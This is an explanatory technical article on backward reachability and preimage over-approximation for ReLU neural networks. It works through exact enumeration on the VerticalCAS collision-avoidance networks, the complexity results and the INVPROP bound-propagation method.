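# Backward reachability and preimage over-approximation for neural networks

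## What a preimage is and why bounding one is hard

Backward reachability analysis of a neural network means finding which inputs lead to a given set of outputs. A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. It might take the position and speed of an aircraft and return a steering command, or take the pixels of an image and return a score for each possible label. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The usual activation in this field is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each place where the activation is applied is called a neuron.

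Engineers who let such networks steer vehicles or machinery want guarantees that hold for every input, but testing can't cover infinitely many inputs. Formal verification tries to prove such guarantees mathematically. Most verification works forward, starting from a fixed set of inputs and proving something about the outputs. Backward analysis starts from unwanted outputs, such as a command that leads to a collision, and looks for the inputs that produce them. These inputs form a region to avoid, which is much more informative to an engineer than a result of "safe" or "unsafe".

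### Images, preimages and what an approximation certifies

The image of a set of inputs X under a network f is the set of outputs f(x) for x in X. The preimage of a set of outputs Y is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) lies in Y. In practice, inputs are restricted to a domain, usually by a minimum and maximum value for each input, and *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the preimage to include only inputs in that domain. Y is called the target set, even when the goal is to avoid it. It is defined by linear inequalities on the outputs, such as those requiring the score for turning left to be at least as high as every other score. A set defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope.

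Computing an exact preimage is rarely feasible, so practical methods compute a simpler set with a known relation to it. An over-approximation, or outer set, provably contains the preimage, while an under-approximation, or inner set, provably lies within it. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both.

The outer and inner sets support different claims. Suppose the target is a collision. The outer set contains the whole preimage, so an input outside it cannot lead to the collision. An input inside it might lead to the collision, or might be included only because the approximation is loose. Every input in the inner set is certain to reach the target, which means a collision in this case, or success if the target is a goal.

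An over-approximation of the inputs that produce *safe* outputs may also contain unsafe inputs, so it can't be declared a safe operating region. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues rule out using over-approximations to prove that at least a given share of inputs meets a requirement, since the volume of an outer set gives only an upper bound on that share. In forward analysis, if an over-approximated image lies wholly inside the goal, the system reaches the goal, and if it lies wholly outside the danger region, the system avoids the danger. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which deals with systems controlled by a neural network, describes this asymmetry. It notes that an over-approximated forward set is sound for both kinds of property, while an over-approximated backward set is sound for only one.

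The whole input domain is always a valid outer set and the empty set is always a valid inner one, so soundness alone doesn't make a bound useful. A good method also produces tight bounds. For outer sets, researchers often measure tightness by the approximation ratio, which is the volume of the over-approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. The best possible ratio is 1. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a small network that assigns each point of a two-by-two square to one of four parking lots. The inputs that belong to the first lot fill a square of area 1, and the first outer polytope, before any refinement, has an area of about 1.4. Sometimes an outer set is empty, which means that no input in the domain reaches the target and the proof of safety is complete.

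### A network small enough to solve by hand

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, give an example with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and a target of 1 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.02.

The first hidden neuron receives x and the second receives x + 1. The graph of f has three straight pieces. It is zero up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 to reach 1 at x = 0, and then rises with slope 2 because both neurons are active. Since f equals 1 at x = 0 and 1.02 at x = 0.01, and no other part of the graph passes through the target, the preimage is the interval [0, 0.01], which is 1/400 of the domain.

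We can't read a preimage off the graph of a network with thousands of neurons and dozens of inputs. We therefore want to know how close a mechanical method comes to [0, 0.01] without using the graph.

### Bounding a network forwards

Nearly every backward method reuses standard techniques developed for the forward direction. These techniques start with intermediate bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each hidden neuron's input z before activation. Interval arithmetic gives a first set of bounds. In the toy network, if x is between −2 and 2, the first neuron's input is in [−2, 2] and the second's is in [−1, 3].

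These limits decide how much the ReLU complicates matters. If u ≤ 0 the neuron is off throughout and its output is 0. If l ≥ 0 it is on throughout and its output equals its input. In both cases the neuron is linear over the range that matters, and a verifier can treat it exactly. The trouble lies with unstable neurons, whose bounds have zero strictly between them. Over [l, u] the graph of such a neuron has a bend, and the smallest convex region that contains the bent line is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Writing a for the neuron's output, the triangle is

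a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits these three constraints to Ehlers, who used them in an early verifier for ReLU networks. They form a linear relaxation, which admits every true pair of input and output but also some false ones. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). For the bounds [−2, 2], the maximum error at that point is 1. For [−0.2, 0.2] it is 0.1, and the area of the triangle is a hundred times smaller. Tighter intermediate bounds therefore make the relaxation much more accurate. They also leave fewer neurons unstable, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and a stable neuron needs no relaxation.

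The next step is to combine the relaxations of all the neurons into bounds on the whole network. The best-known family of methods for this is named after CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's decision. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. This version keeps the sloping upper edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, a ≥ αz, where the verifier can choose whichever α from 0 to 1 works best. The calculation starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. To bound that sum from above, the verifier replaces each activation that has a positive weight with its upper line and each one that has a negative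 weight with its lower line. This gives a linear expression in the last layer's inputs, which are themselves linear in the previous layer's activations. The verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until the expression depends only on the input x. The upper bound and the matching lower bound are then linear functions of x that hold everywhere in the domain.

This back-substitution gives tighter bounds than propagating intervals through the layers, because it accounts for different neurons depending on the same inputs. It is still forward analysis, even though the calculation runs from output to input, because it bounds the outputs of a known set of inputs.

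In the toy network, the upper lines are 0.5x + 1 for the first neuron and 0.75x + 1.5 for the second, so f(x) ≤ 1.25x + 2.5. With α = 1 for both neurons, the lower bound is f(x) ≥ 2x + 1. Zhang and colleagues use bounds like these to compute an outer set. Any input that reaches the target has f(x) ≥ 1, so the upper bound at that input must also be at least 1, which requires x ≥ −1.2. It also has f(x) ≤ 1.02, so the lower bound must be at most 1.02, which requires x ≤ 0.01. The outer set is therefore [−1.2, 0.01]. It contains the whole preimage and its right end is exact, but it is 121 times as long as the preimage.

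Input splitting is the usual remedy. The verifier cuts the domain into parts, bounds the network on each part separately and takes the union of the results. In the toy example, cutting the domain at its midpoint, 0, is enough to recover the true preimage. On [0, 2] both neurons are on, f(x) is exactly 2x + 1, and the bounds give [0, 0.01]. On [−2, 0] the first neuron is off and the upper bound falls to 0.5x + 1, which reaches 1 only at x = 0. The example favors splitting because the first neuron switches exactly at the midpoint and there is only one input. With d inputs, halving every dimension of a box once produces 2^d smaller boxes, which is infeasible for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

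### Why the reverse direction is harder

Running a network in reverse, undoing one layer at a time from the target set back to the input, is hard because networks are not injective, meaning that many inputs can share one output. A ReLU outputs 0 for every z ≤ 0, so a set that travels backward through it can become infinitely large, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) observes. The leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative numbers, is invertible, but *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) notes that the weight matrices may still have no inverse. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives a minimal example with no activation. The map −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 has two input variables and one output, and the preimage of the interval from 2 to 3 is an infinite band across the plane.

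How tightly a layer's output constrains its input depends on the particular input. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) analysed the preimage of a single output point under one ReLU layer. Every neuron with a positive output gives an equation that the input must satisfy, while every neuron at zero gives only an inequality. With enough independent equations, the input is unique. Otherwise the equations leave some directions free, and the preimage is bounded only if the inequalities limit movement in all of them. Behrmann and colleagues tested this on a network for handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and 3,500 neurons in its first layer. Where at least 784 neurons were positive, they took the layer's output to determine the image. Between 723 and 784 they found both bounded and unbounded preimages, and below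 that only unbounded ones. In a smaller network, with 100 neurons in the first layer, they altered a picture of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and again until it looked like a 4, without changing the output of any first-layer neuron. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same output, is coNP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

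A bounded input domain makes every preimage bounded, but only in a formal sense, because a preimage that would otherwise be unbounded now extends to the edge of the domain.

A preimage's shape can also make it hard to bound. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to imitate the parabola x²/20 and computed the preimage of the outputs from 100 to 105. It consists of two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48], one for each arm of the curve. (These differ from the parabola's own preimage because the network was trained only on inputs between −20 and 20.) Any convex set that contains both intervals must also contain the gap between them, so even the smallest is about 23 times as long as the two intervals combined. Only a union of several sets can do better, however tight the bounds are, which is a large part of why input splitting matters so much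 in this field.

Changing a network's width does not rule out both disconnected and unbounded regions. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows that narrow enough networks give each class a connected region, but that a width of one neuron more than the number of inputs is enough to allow disconnected ones. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) proves that networks with two or more inputs, and no hidden layer wider than the input, cannot approximate any function that takes some value on a bounded, separate piece of the input space. Narrow networks therefore avoid disconnected regions but produce unbounded ones, and they lose much of their usefulness. A union of enough polytopes can describe any preimage of a ReLU network exactly, but *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*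 (2026) notes that computing it is #P-hard, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Approximation is therefore unavoidable, but forward verification methods work best when the input set is small. A verifier that checks whether slight noise can change the label of one photograph starts from a tiny box around that photograph, and many neurons are stable over such a small box. In the backward problem, we know only that the input lies somewhere in the domain. The intermediate bounds are then at their widest, many neurons are unstable, and loose relaxations in one layer widen the bounds of the next. Kotha and colleagues call the resulting bounds almost vacuous.

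The missing information is in the output constraint, which ordinary bound propagation does not use while it computes intermediate bounds. In the calculation above, the target entered only at the last step, after the triangles had been built from the full range of −2 to 2. The input to the toy network's first hidden neuron is x, so the tightest correct bounds on it are the same as the preimage, [0, 0.01], rather than [−2, 2]. Kotha and colleagues compare three ways of looking for these tighter bounds.

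Using only the constraints that come before the neuron, that is, the input domain, gives [−2, 2].

The constraints after the neuron require two ReLU outputs to add up to at most 1.02. Neither output can be negative, so the first, which is this neuron's output, is between 0 and 1.02. The neuron's input is therefore at most 1.02 but has no lower limit, because every negative input gives an output of 0.

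Together, the constraints before and after limit x to [0, 0.01]. They do so because the two hidden neurons share an input, and the second always receives exactly 1 more than the first. If the first received a negative number, the second would receive less than 1, and the sum of their outputs would be below the target. So the first neuron's input is at least 0, the output is 2x + 1, and x can be at most 0.01.

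Computing the first two answers separately and intersecting them gives [−2, 1.02], which is about 300 times wider than the true answer. The constraints have to be applied jointly. This also narrows the first neuron's input to [0, 0.01] and the second's to [1, 1.01], so both neurons are on, no triangle relaxation is needed, and the bounds on the network are exact.

Joint constraints also make the calculation circular. In forward propagation, a layer's bounds depend only on the layers before it, so a verifier can work through the network once, from first layer to last. With an output constraint, the first layer's bounds also depend on the relaxations in every layer between it and the output. Those relaxations depend on their own layers' bounds, which depend in turn on the first layer's. The same circular dependency arises in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*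 (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), whose method splits a problem in two by assuming that some neuron is on in one half and off in the other. The assumption restricts the layers before that neuron as well as those after it, but standard propagation tightens only the later ones. INVPROP, the algorithm developed by Kotha and colleagues, handles the circular dependency by repeatedly tightening every layer's bounds using the latest bounds on all the others.

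### The same question about programs

Program analysts faced a version of this problem before it became popular in work on neural networks. Abstract interpretation reasons about a program by tracking simple sets of possible values, such as intervals or polyhedra, instead of the exact sets. It can run forward to approximate the states that the program can reach, or backward to approximate the states from which the program can reach a given state. *An iterative approach to precondition inference using constrained Horn clauses* (Kafle, Gallagher and colleagues, 2018) uses an outer set in the way described above. It over-approximates the starting states that can lead to an error and treats the remaining states as a safe precondition, meaning a condition that rules out the error if it holds at the start.

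Their running example has the same awkward geometry. A short program takes two whole numbers, a and b, replaces a by its distance from 100, subtracts 2 from b that many times, and fails if b ends at zero. The unsafe starting values are those with b = |2a − 200|. They form a V in the plane, and the smallest convex set containing the V also includes everything between its arms. Programs are harder than ReLU networks in one respect, because the most general safe precondition of a program is not computable in general. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its exact preimage is computable, though computing it is seldom practical.

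Program analysis also offers a precedent for alternating forward and backward passes. *Combining Forward and Backward Abstract Interpretation of Horn Clauses* (2017) shows that forward and backward analyses need no repetition when both are exact, but that alternating over-approximating analyses tightens the result each round until it stops changing. Repeated passes over a network help for the same reason. Each layer's bounds are approximate, and any values one pass rules out leave a smaller range to relax in the next.

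## Exact preimages of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network

If a ReLU network has few enough neurons, an algorithm can compute its preimages exactly. VerticalCAS is a useful test case because its inputs and outputs have plain physical meanings. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues built it in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) as a simplified, open-source policy loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, a system that tells airline pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

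VerticalCAS has five inputs. The first three are the other aircraft's altitude relative to the pilot's own, up to 8,000 feet above or below, and the climb rate of each aircraft, up to 100 feet per second in either direction. The fourth is the time until the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the fifth is the system's previous advisory. There are nine possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action from the pilot. The rest are "do not climb", "do not descend" and six instructions to climb or descend at a minimum of 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute, some more urgent than others.

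The policy began as a large lookup table, which Julian and colleagues compressed into neural networks so that it would fit on aircraft hardware. They trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has four inputs and nine outputs. The system issues the advisory whose output is highest.

### What the preimage of an advisory shows

"Clear of conflict" is the first output, so its target set consists of the outputs that satisfy eight linear inequalities, y₁ ≥ y₂, y₁ ≥ y₃ and so on up to y₁ ≥ y₉. The preimage is the set of all encounters in which the network would give no advisory. An engineer can intersect it with the encounters in which giving no advisory would be dangerous. If the intersection is empty, the network never makes this error. Otherwise, the intersection contains every encounter in which it does.

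Ordinary verification gives much less information than a preimage, which would show the full regions where a network fails. Julian and colleagues divided the dangerous encounters into small slices and ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours with the verifier Reluplex. They found 3,957 counterexamples, each a single input. They then drew a heat map of these points to see where the networks failed, but it had vertical stripes because Reluplex tended to return points on the edge of a slice.

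The shape of a preimage can also expose a fault that nobody thought to test for. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) gave an exact algorithm for computing preimages and applied it to a network trained on data from HorizontalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to turn left or right. The paper pointed to a flaw in an earlier HorizontalCAS network from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). That network's map of advisories had islands of "strong right" surrounded by "weak right". A pilot flying into one would be told to turn hard, then gently, then hard again, even as the danger receded.

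Exact borders between advisories matter even more when an analysis follows an encounter over time. Julian and Kochenderfer did this by dividing the possible situations into cells. If a cell straddles a border, the analysis has to allow for either advisory, so it includes situations that can't arise. Matoba and Fleuret estimated how often cells straddle a border on an evenly spaced grid. With 40 divisions in each of three dimensions, about 5% did, and with 200 divisions (8 million cells), 1% still did. The resulting errors can compound at each time step. With exact preimages, the analysis can apply each advisory only to the situations that trigger it.

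### Inverting one layer at a time

The exact algorithm starts from the target set and alternates between two rules, one for the affine part of a layer (the weights and bias) and one for the ReLU.

The affine rule is substitution. Suppose the target is the set of y with Cy ≤ d, and the layer computes y = Wx + b. An input x reaches the target exactly when C(Wx + b) ≤ d, which rearranges to

CWx ≤ d − Cb.

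This is again a set of linear inequalities, and there are as many as before. The rule never inverts W, so it works even when W has no inverse.

The ReLU rule considers every combination of neurons being on or off. A layer of n neurons has 2^n such patterns. For each one, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Wherever the pattern holds, ReLU(z) equals Dz, so the inputs that reach the target are those with

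zᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron that is on, zᵢ ≤ 0 for every neuron that is off, and CDz ≤ d.

Each pattern gives one convex piece, possibly empty or unbounded, and the preimage under the ReLU is the union of all the pieces. Forets and Schilling point out a shortcut for the pattern with every neuron off. The ReLU outputs only zero there, so the preimage contains the whole region if zero is in the target and none of it otherwise.

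The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the algorithm can carry each piece back through the next layer separately. It uses linear programming, the standard method for optimizing under linear inequalities, to find and discard pieces whose inequalities contradict one another. When it reaches the input, it clips the remaining pieces to the domain. Forets and Schilling trace the idea to Maire's 1999 work, which pulled polyhedra back through networks to extract readable rules. Maire's method had to approximate the smooth sigmoid activation, which most networks used at the time, with linear pieces, but the result is exact for ReLUs. Matoba and Fleuret show that similar formulas cover convolutions, max-pooling and residual blocks, which are common parts of image classifiers.

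We can run the algorithm by hand on the toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) with the target [1, 1.02]. The output is the sum of the two activations, a₁ and a₂, so the affine rule turns the target into the infinite diagonal strip 1 ≤ a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.02. The ReLU rule then gives four cases, and the first affine layer sets z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 1.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Piece before the ReLU | Inputs x |
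|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0, 1 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.02 | [0, 0.01] |
| off | on | z₁ ≤ 0, 1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1.02 | only 0 |
| on | off | 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1.02, z₂ ≤ 0 | none |
| off | off | empty, since the output would be 0 | none |

The piece with both neurons on is a bounded sliver. The next two are half-strips extending infinitely, one to the left and one downward. But the network can only produce hidden inputs on the line z₂ = z₁ + 1. That line passes through the sliver, touches the left half-strip at a single point and misses the downward one. The union is [0, 0.01], the true preimage.

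### Two million patterns for 131 polytopes

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, ran Matoba and Fleuret's method on VerticalCAS. They used nine networks much smaller than the originals, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons, and fixed the other aircraft's climb rate, which left three free inputs. Each network's exact preimage of "clear of conflict" consisted of 49 to 253 polytopes, with an average of 131. Each preimage took about 6,360 seconds (an hour and three-quarters) to compute.

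The computing time hardly depended on the number of polytopes in the preimage. The network with 253 polytopes took no longer than the one with 49, which suggests that the method spent almost all its time on patterns that contributed nothing. A layer of 21 neurons has 2,097,152 patterns, so each took about 3 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also inverted a 20-neuron network for the parking-lot task, which has half as many patterns and took half as long, about 3,175 seconds. At the same rate, a layer of 30 neurons would take more than five weeks and a layer of 40 more than a century.

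Additional layers make this worse, because every piece left after one layer can split again at the next. A network with k layers of n neurons has up to 2^(kn) patterns. The original VerticalCAS networks had six layers of 45 neurons, which allows 2^270 patterns, or roughly 10^81. Zhang and colleagues report that the exact method could not handle a cart-pole balancing controller with two layers of 64 neurons, even though it has only four inputs.

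Matoba and Fleuret avoided the problem by training a smaller network. Julian and Kochenderfer had used five layers of 25 neurons to predict a numerical value for each advisory, and their network selected the right advisory 97% to 98% of the time. But the system only needs the best advisory. Matoba and Fleuret trained directly on that choice and used the mirror symmetry between left and right turns, which let them reach over 97% accuracy with a single layer of 24 neurons. The network they inverted had 16 neurons and was about 96% accurate. They also fixed the angle between the two aircraft, leaving two inputs. With 16 neurons there are 65,536 patterns to check, compared with 2^125 for the five-layer network.

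### Why counting is harder than finding

Even the basic verification question, whether any input reaches the target, is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input checks it quickly, but no known method finds such an input efficiently in every case. Computing the whole preimage is closer to counting solutions. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are each quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in #P.

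*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and also belongs to #P. The proof adapts the one that Katz and others used for NP-completeness, which translates logical formulas into networks. The formulas are lists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

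1 − ReLU(1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃).

This equals 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The sum over all m clauses is m exactly when the formula is true. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the preimage of m is therefore the set of solutions to the formula, so counting the inputs in the preimage counts the solutions. A complete list of these inputs would give their number, so computing an exact preimage is #P-hard too.

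Counting the bad inputs also settles whether any exist, because any number above zero means that one does. Finding one counterexample proves that the network is unsafe, but it gives almost no information about how many others there are. For some types of formula, finding one solution is easy but counting them all is #P-hard. Similarly, a network could fail so often that a few random tests expose it, while its exact failure rate remains infeasible to compute.

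This weakens a conjecture of Matoba and Fleuret, who expected finding a preimage to take roughly as much computation as a single verification. They reasoned correctly that both may have to examine every pattern in the worst case. But a verifier can stop at the first bad input, while an algorithm that computes the preimage has to find them all.

A linear region of a network is a part of the input space on which the network is a single affine function. Counting these regions is hard even without a target. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that it is #P-hard for networks with only one hidden layer, and that even approximating the number is hard for networks with two or more.

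These results apply when the number of inputs can grow. With few inputs the situation is much better, because most patterns never occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and n such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 21 neurons and three free inputs, this is 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562. More than 99.9% of the patterns in the VerticalCAS experiment were therefore impossible from the start.

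### Visiting only the regions that exist

An algorithm can avoid the impossible patterns by moving from each region to its neighbors. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer as follows:

1. Pick any input, run the network on it and record which neurons are on. This pattern defines the first region.
2. Reverse one neuron's inequality, leaving the others unchanged, and use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new set. If so, the new pattern is a neighboring region, which joins a queue.
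3. Repeat for every neuron, then for every region in the queue, skipping patterns already checked.

Xu and colleagues prove that this search finds every region, because from any region some single reversal leads one step closer to any other. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later layers bend wherever they cross those of earlier layers, so the algorithm finds the regions of the first layer, then searches inside each one for the regions of the second, and so on. In a bounded domain, it can also ignore any neuron whose boundary does not pass through the domain.

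This search gives an exact preimage if we add the target's inequalities to those of each region, since the network is affine there. There can be far fewer regions than possible patterns. One network of Xu and colleagues, with two inputs and 20 neurons, had 91 regions in the square they studied, compared with over a million patterns. Another, with layers of 10 and 5 neurons, had 41 regions, compared with 32,768 patterns. On the small VerticalCAS networks, the search would need at most about 33,000 feasibility checks (1,562 regions times 21 neurons) instead of two million.

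*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) computes exact backward reachable sets for systems controlled by ReLU networks. It can be used to find states from which a system is sure to settle at a stable resting point. It starts with a small region around that point, where the system is affine and easy to analyze, and enlarges the region by repeatedly computing which states lead into it. The computation needed for each backward step grows quickly, but the method is considerably faster if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected target is then also connected, so a search that has found one piece of the preimage can reach all the others without leaving it.

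Traversal loses its advantage when the network has many inputs. If a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, every pattern can occur. Xu and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and layers of 40 and 20 neurons. Its first layer alone could create 2^40 regions, about a trillion, so they searched only small neighborhoods around 50 images. When each pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found inputs that changed the classification for 11 of the images. With a limit of 0.05, some searches passed through more than 10,000 regions before finding the first such input.

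They also tested three safety properties on ACAS Xu, a different set of collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. For two of the properties, the first region they visited was enough to identify every network that violated the property. For the third, they found most of the violations only after visiting about 10,000 regions. These are good results for verification, but they show little about how much computation a full preimage takes, because the search can stop at the first violation.

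### Boxing the inverse

Researchers had looked for ways to invert a layer with less computation before VerticalCAS became a test case for exact preimages. In 2019, Dathathri and others used interpolation, a technique from logic. Given two statements that contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement, ideally a simpler one, that follows from the first and still contradicts the second. It can serve as a compact description of the values that lead to the target. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

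A much faster option is to replace the set with a box at each activation, keeping only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The activation can then be inverted by inverting these limits one neuron at a time, without enumerating patterns. Forets and Schilling tried this on a network with two neurons per layer. They used leaky ReLUs because ordinary ReLUs would have made the boxes unbounded. This was about 100 times faster than the exact calculation, but the resulting set was visibly larger. Boxing also works for the sigmoid, which has no linear pieces.

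In the toy network, the smallest box around the two activations limits each to [0, 1.02], so inverting the ReLU leaves only z₁ ≤ 1.02 and z₂ ≤ 1.02. Since z₂ = x + 1, x can be at most 0.02, and its only lower limit is the edge of the domain at −2. The outer set is therefore [−2, 0.02], which is 202 times as long as the true preimage. This precision is lost because the box drops the requirement that the two activations add up to at least 1, which was the only constraint ruling out negative inputs.

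## INVPROP: using the output constraint to tighten every layer

Boxing treats every neuron separately, which makes it fast but prevents it from finding a useful lower limit on x in the toy network. INVPROP, the algorithm of Kotha and colleagues, handles the input domain, the layers and the output constraint in one calculation. It avoids enumerating on/off patterns by relaxing each unstable neuron to its triangle. The resulting outer set is looser than the exact preimage, but INVPROP can compute it in seconds for a network with hundreds of neurons.

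### An outer set made of half-spaces

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane. For any direction c, a vector with one entry per input, let m be the smallest value of c·x over the preimage. The half-space c·x ≥ m then contains the preimage. Intersecting these half-spaces over all directions gives the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the preimage. Intersecting finitely many gives a somewhat larger set, which fits better as we add directions.

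Each half-space therefore requires a solution to this problem:

minimize c·x, subject to x being in the domain and f(x) being in the target.

Forward verification has the network in the other place. It minimizes c·f(x), a combination of the outputs, over a known set of inputs.

Any lower bound on m is sound. Using a value below m moves the boundary of the half-space away from the preimage, so the half-space still contains all of it. Higher bounds give tighter sets.

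The simplest directions each bound one input. Setting c = (1, 0, …, 0) gives a lower limit on the first input, and c = (−1, 0, …, 0) gives an upper limit. Two such directions per input produce a box. For problems with two inputs, Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions spaced 9 degrees apart, which can follow a curved outline much more closely than a box can.

### From an integer program to multipliers

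The minimization becomes a mixed-integer linear program if we introduce variables for every neuron's input z and output a. The affine layers are linear equations and the target is a set of linear inequalities, Hy + d ≤ 0, so only the ReLU needs special treatment. The usual encoding adds a variable δ for each unstable neuron, which must be 0 or 1, and requires

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

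When δ = 0, these inequalities force a to be 0, and when δ = 1, they force a to equal z. The program is exact, so its solution is the true m. But solving it is NP-hard, like the basic verification problem.

If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program, and eliminating δ leaves exactly the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. Linear programs are much easier to solve, but the intermediate bounds are very loose at the start, and tightening them takes two linear programs for every neuron in the network, repeated several times. Kotha and colleagues considered this too much computation.

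They therefore turned to the Lagrangian dual, which replaces constraints with penalties. Take a vector γ with one nonnegative entry for each inequality in the target, and consider

the minimum of c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d) over all x in the domain.

This minimum is never more than m. At any input in the preimage, Hf(x) + d has no positive entries, so the penalty can only lower the value. Minimizing over the whole domain, which includes the preimage, can also only lower the result. Every choice of γ therefore gives a valid lower bound on m, and the task is to find a γ that makes the bound high.

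The output constraint is now part of the quantity to minimize, and the only remaining constraint on x is the input domain. Ordinary bound propagation can handle this because the expression c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d) is the output of a slightly larger network, with an extra connection carrying the input directly to the end. Kotha and colleagues used this equivalence to implement INVPROP with standard verification tools.

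### The bound in closed form

Applying the same duality to the layers and the triangles gives a formula that needs no solver. Kotha and colleagues first fold H and d into the last layer, so the target requires the network's outputs to be at most zero. The network has L layers, and layer i has weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ. Each layer's equation gets a vector of multipliers νᵢ, and each edge of each triangle gets a nonnegative multiplier.

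With all these constraints moved into the objective, the hidden variables z and a are free to take any value. If one of them had a nonzero coefficient, the minimum would be minus infinity and the bound would be useless. The multipliers must therefore make every such coefficient cancel. This requirement determines them one layer at a time, starting from the output:

1. At the last layer, set ν_L = −γ.
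2. For each earlier layer i, compute ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁, which has one entry per neuron.
3. Obtain νᵢ from ν̂ᵢ by applying the rule below to each neuron, and continue to layer i − 1.

| State of the neuron | Its entry in νᵢ |
|---|---|
| on | ν̂ |
| off | 0 |
| unstable, with ν̂ ≥ 0 | ν̂ · u/(u − l) |
| unstable, with ν̂ < 0 | ν̂ · α |

The first layer gives r = c − W₁ᵀν₁, which is the remaining coefficient of each input. The lower bound on m is then

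g = Σ min(rₖlₖ, rₖuₖ) − Σ νᵢ·bᵢ + Σ ulν̂/(u − l).

The first sum runs over the inputs, whose limits are lₖ and uₖ, and sets each input to whichever limit makes the total smaller. The second collects the biases. The third runs over the unstable neurons with positive ν̂ and accounts for how much the triangles loosen the bound. Since l is negative and u is positive for these neurons, each term lowers the bound, by an amount that approaches zero as either limit does.

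The multiplier α sets the slope of the lower bound on an unstable neuron's activation, and the vector γ sets how strongly the output constraint counts. Each activation enters the objective with weight −ν̂. If this weight is negative, larger activations make the total smaller, so the bound uses the triangle's upper edge, which has slope u/(u − l). If the weight is positive, smaller activations make the total smaller, so the bound uses the two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Combining these with weights 1 − α and α gives the single line a ≥ αz, which is the adjustable line in CROWN's relaxation. Each unstable neuron can have its own α.

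The same recursion bounds a hidden neuron. Setting c to zero and subtracting 1 from the neuron's entry in νᵢ gives a lower bound on its input. Adding 1 instead and reversing the sign of the result gives an upper bound. If γ = 0, all the multipliers after the neuron are zero, and the calculation is ordinary bound propagation from the neuron back through the earlier layers. A positive γ adds a contribution from the output, which passes back through the later layers and combines with the neuron's own, so the constraints before and after the neuron jointly determine the bound.

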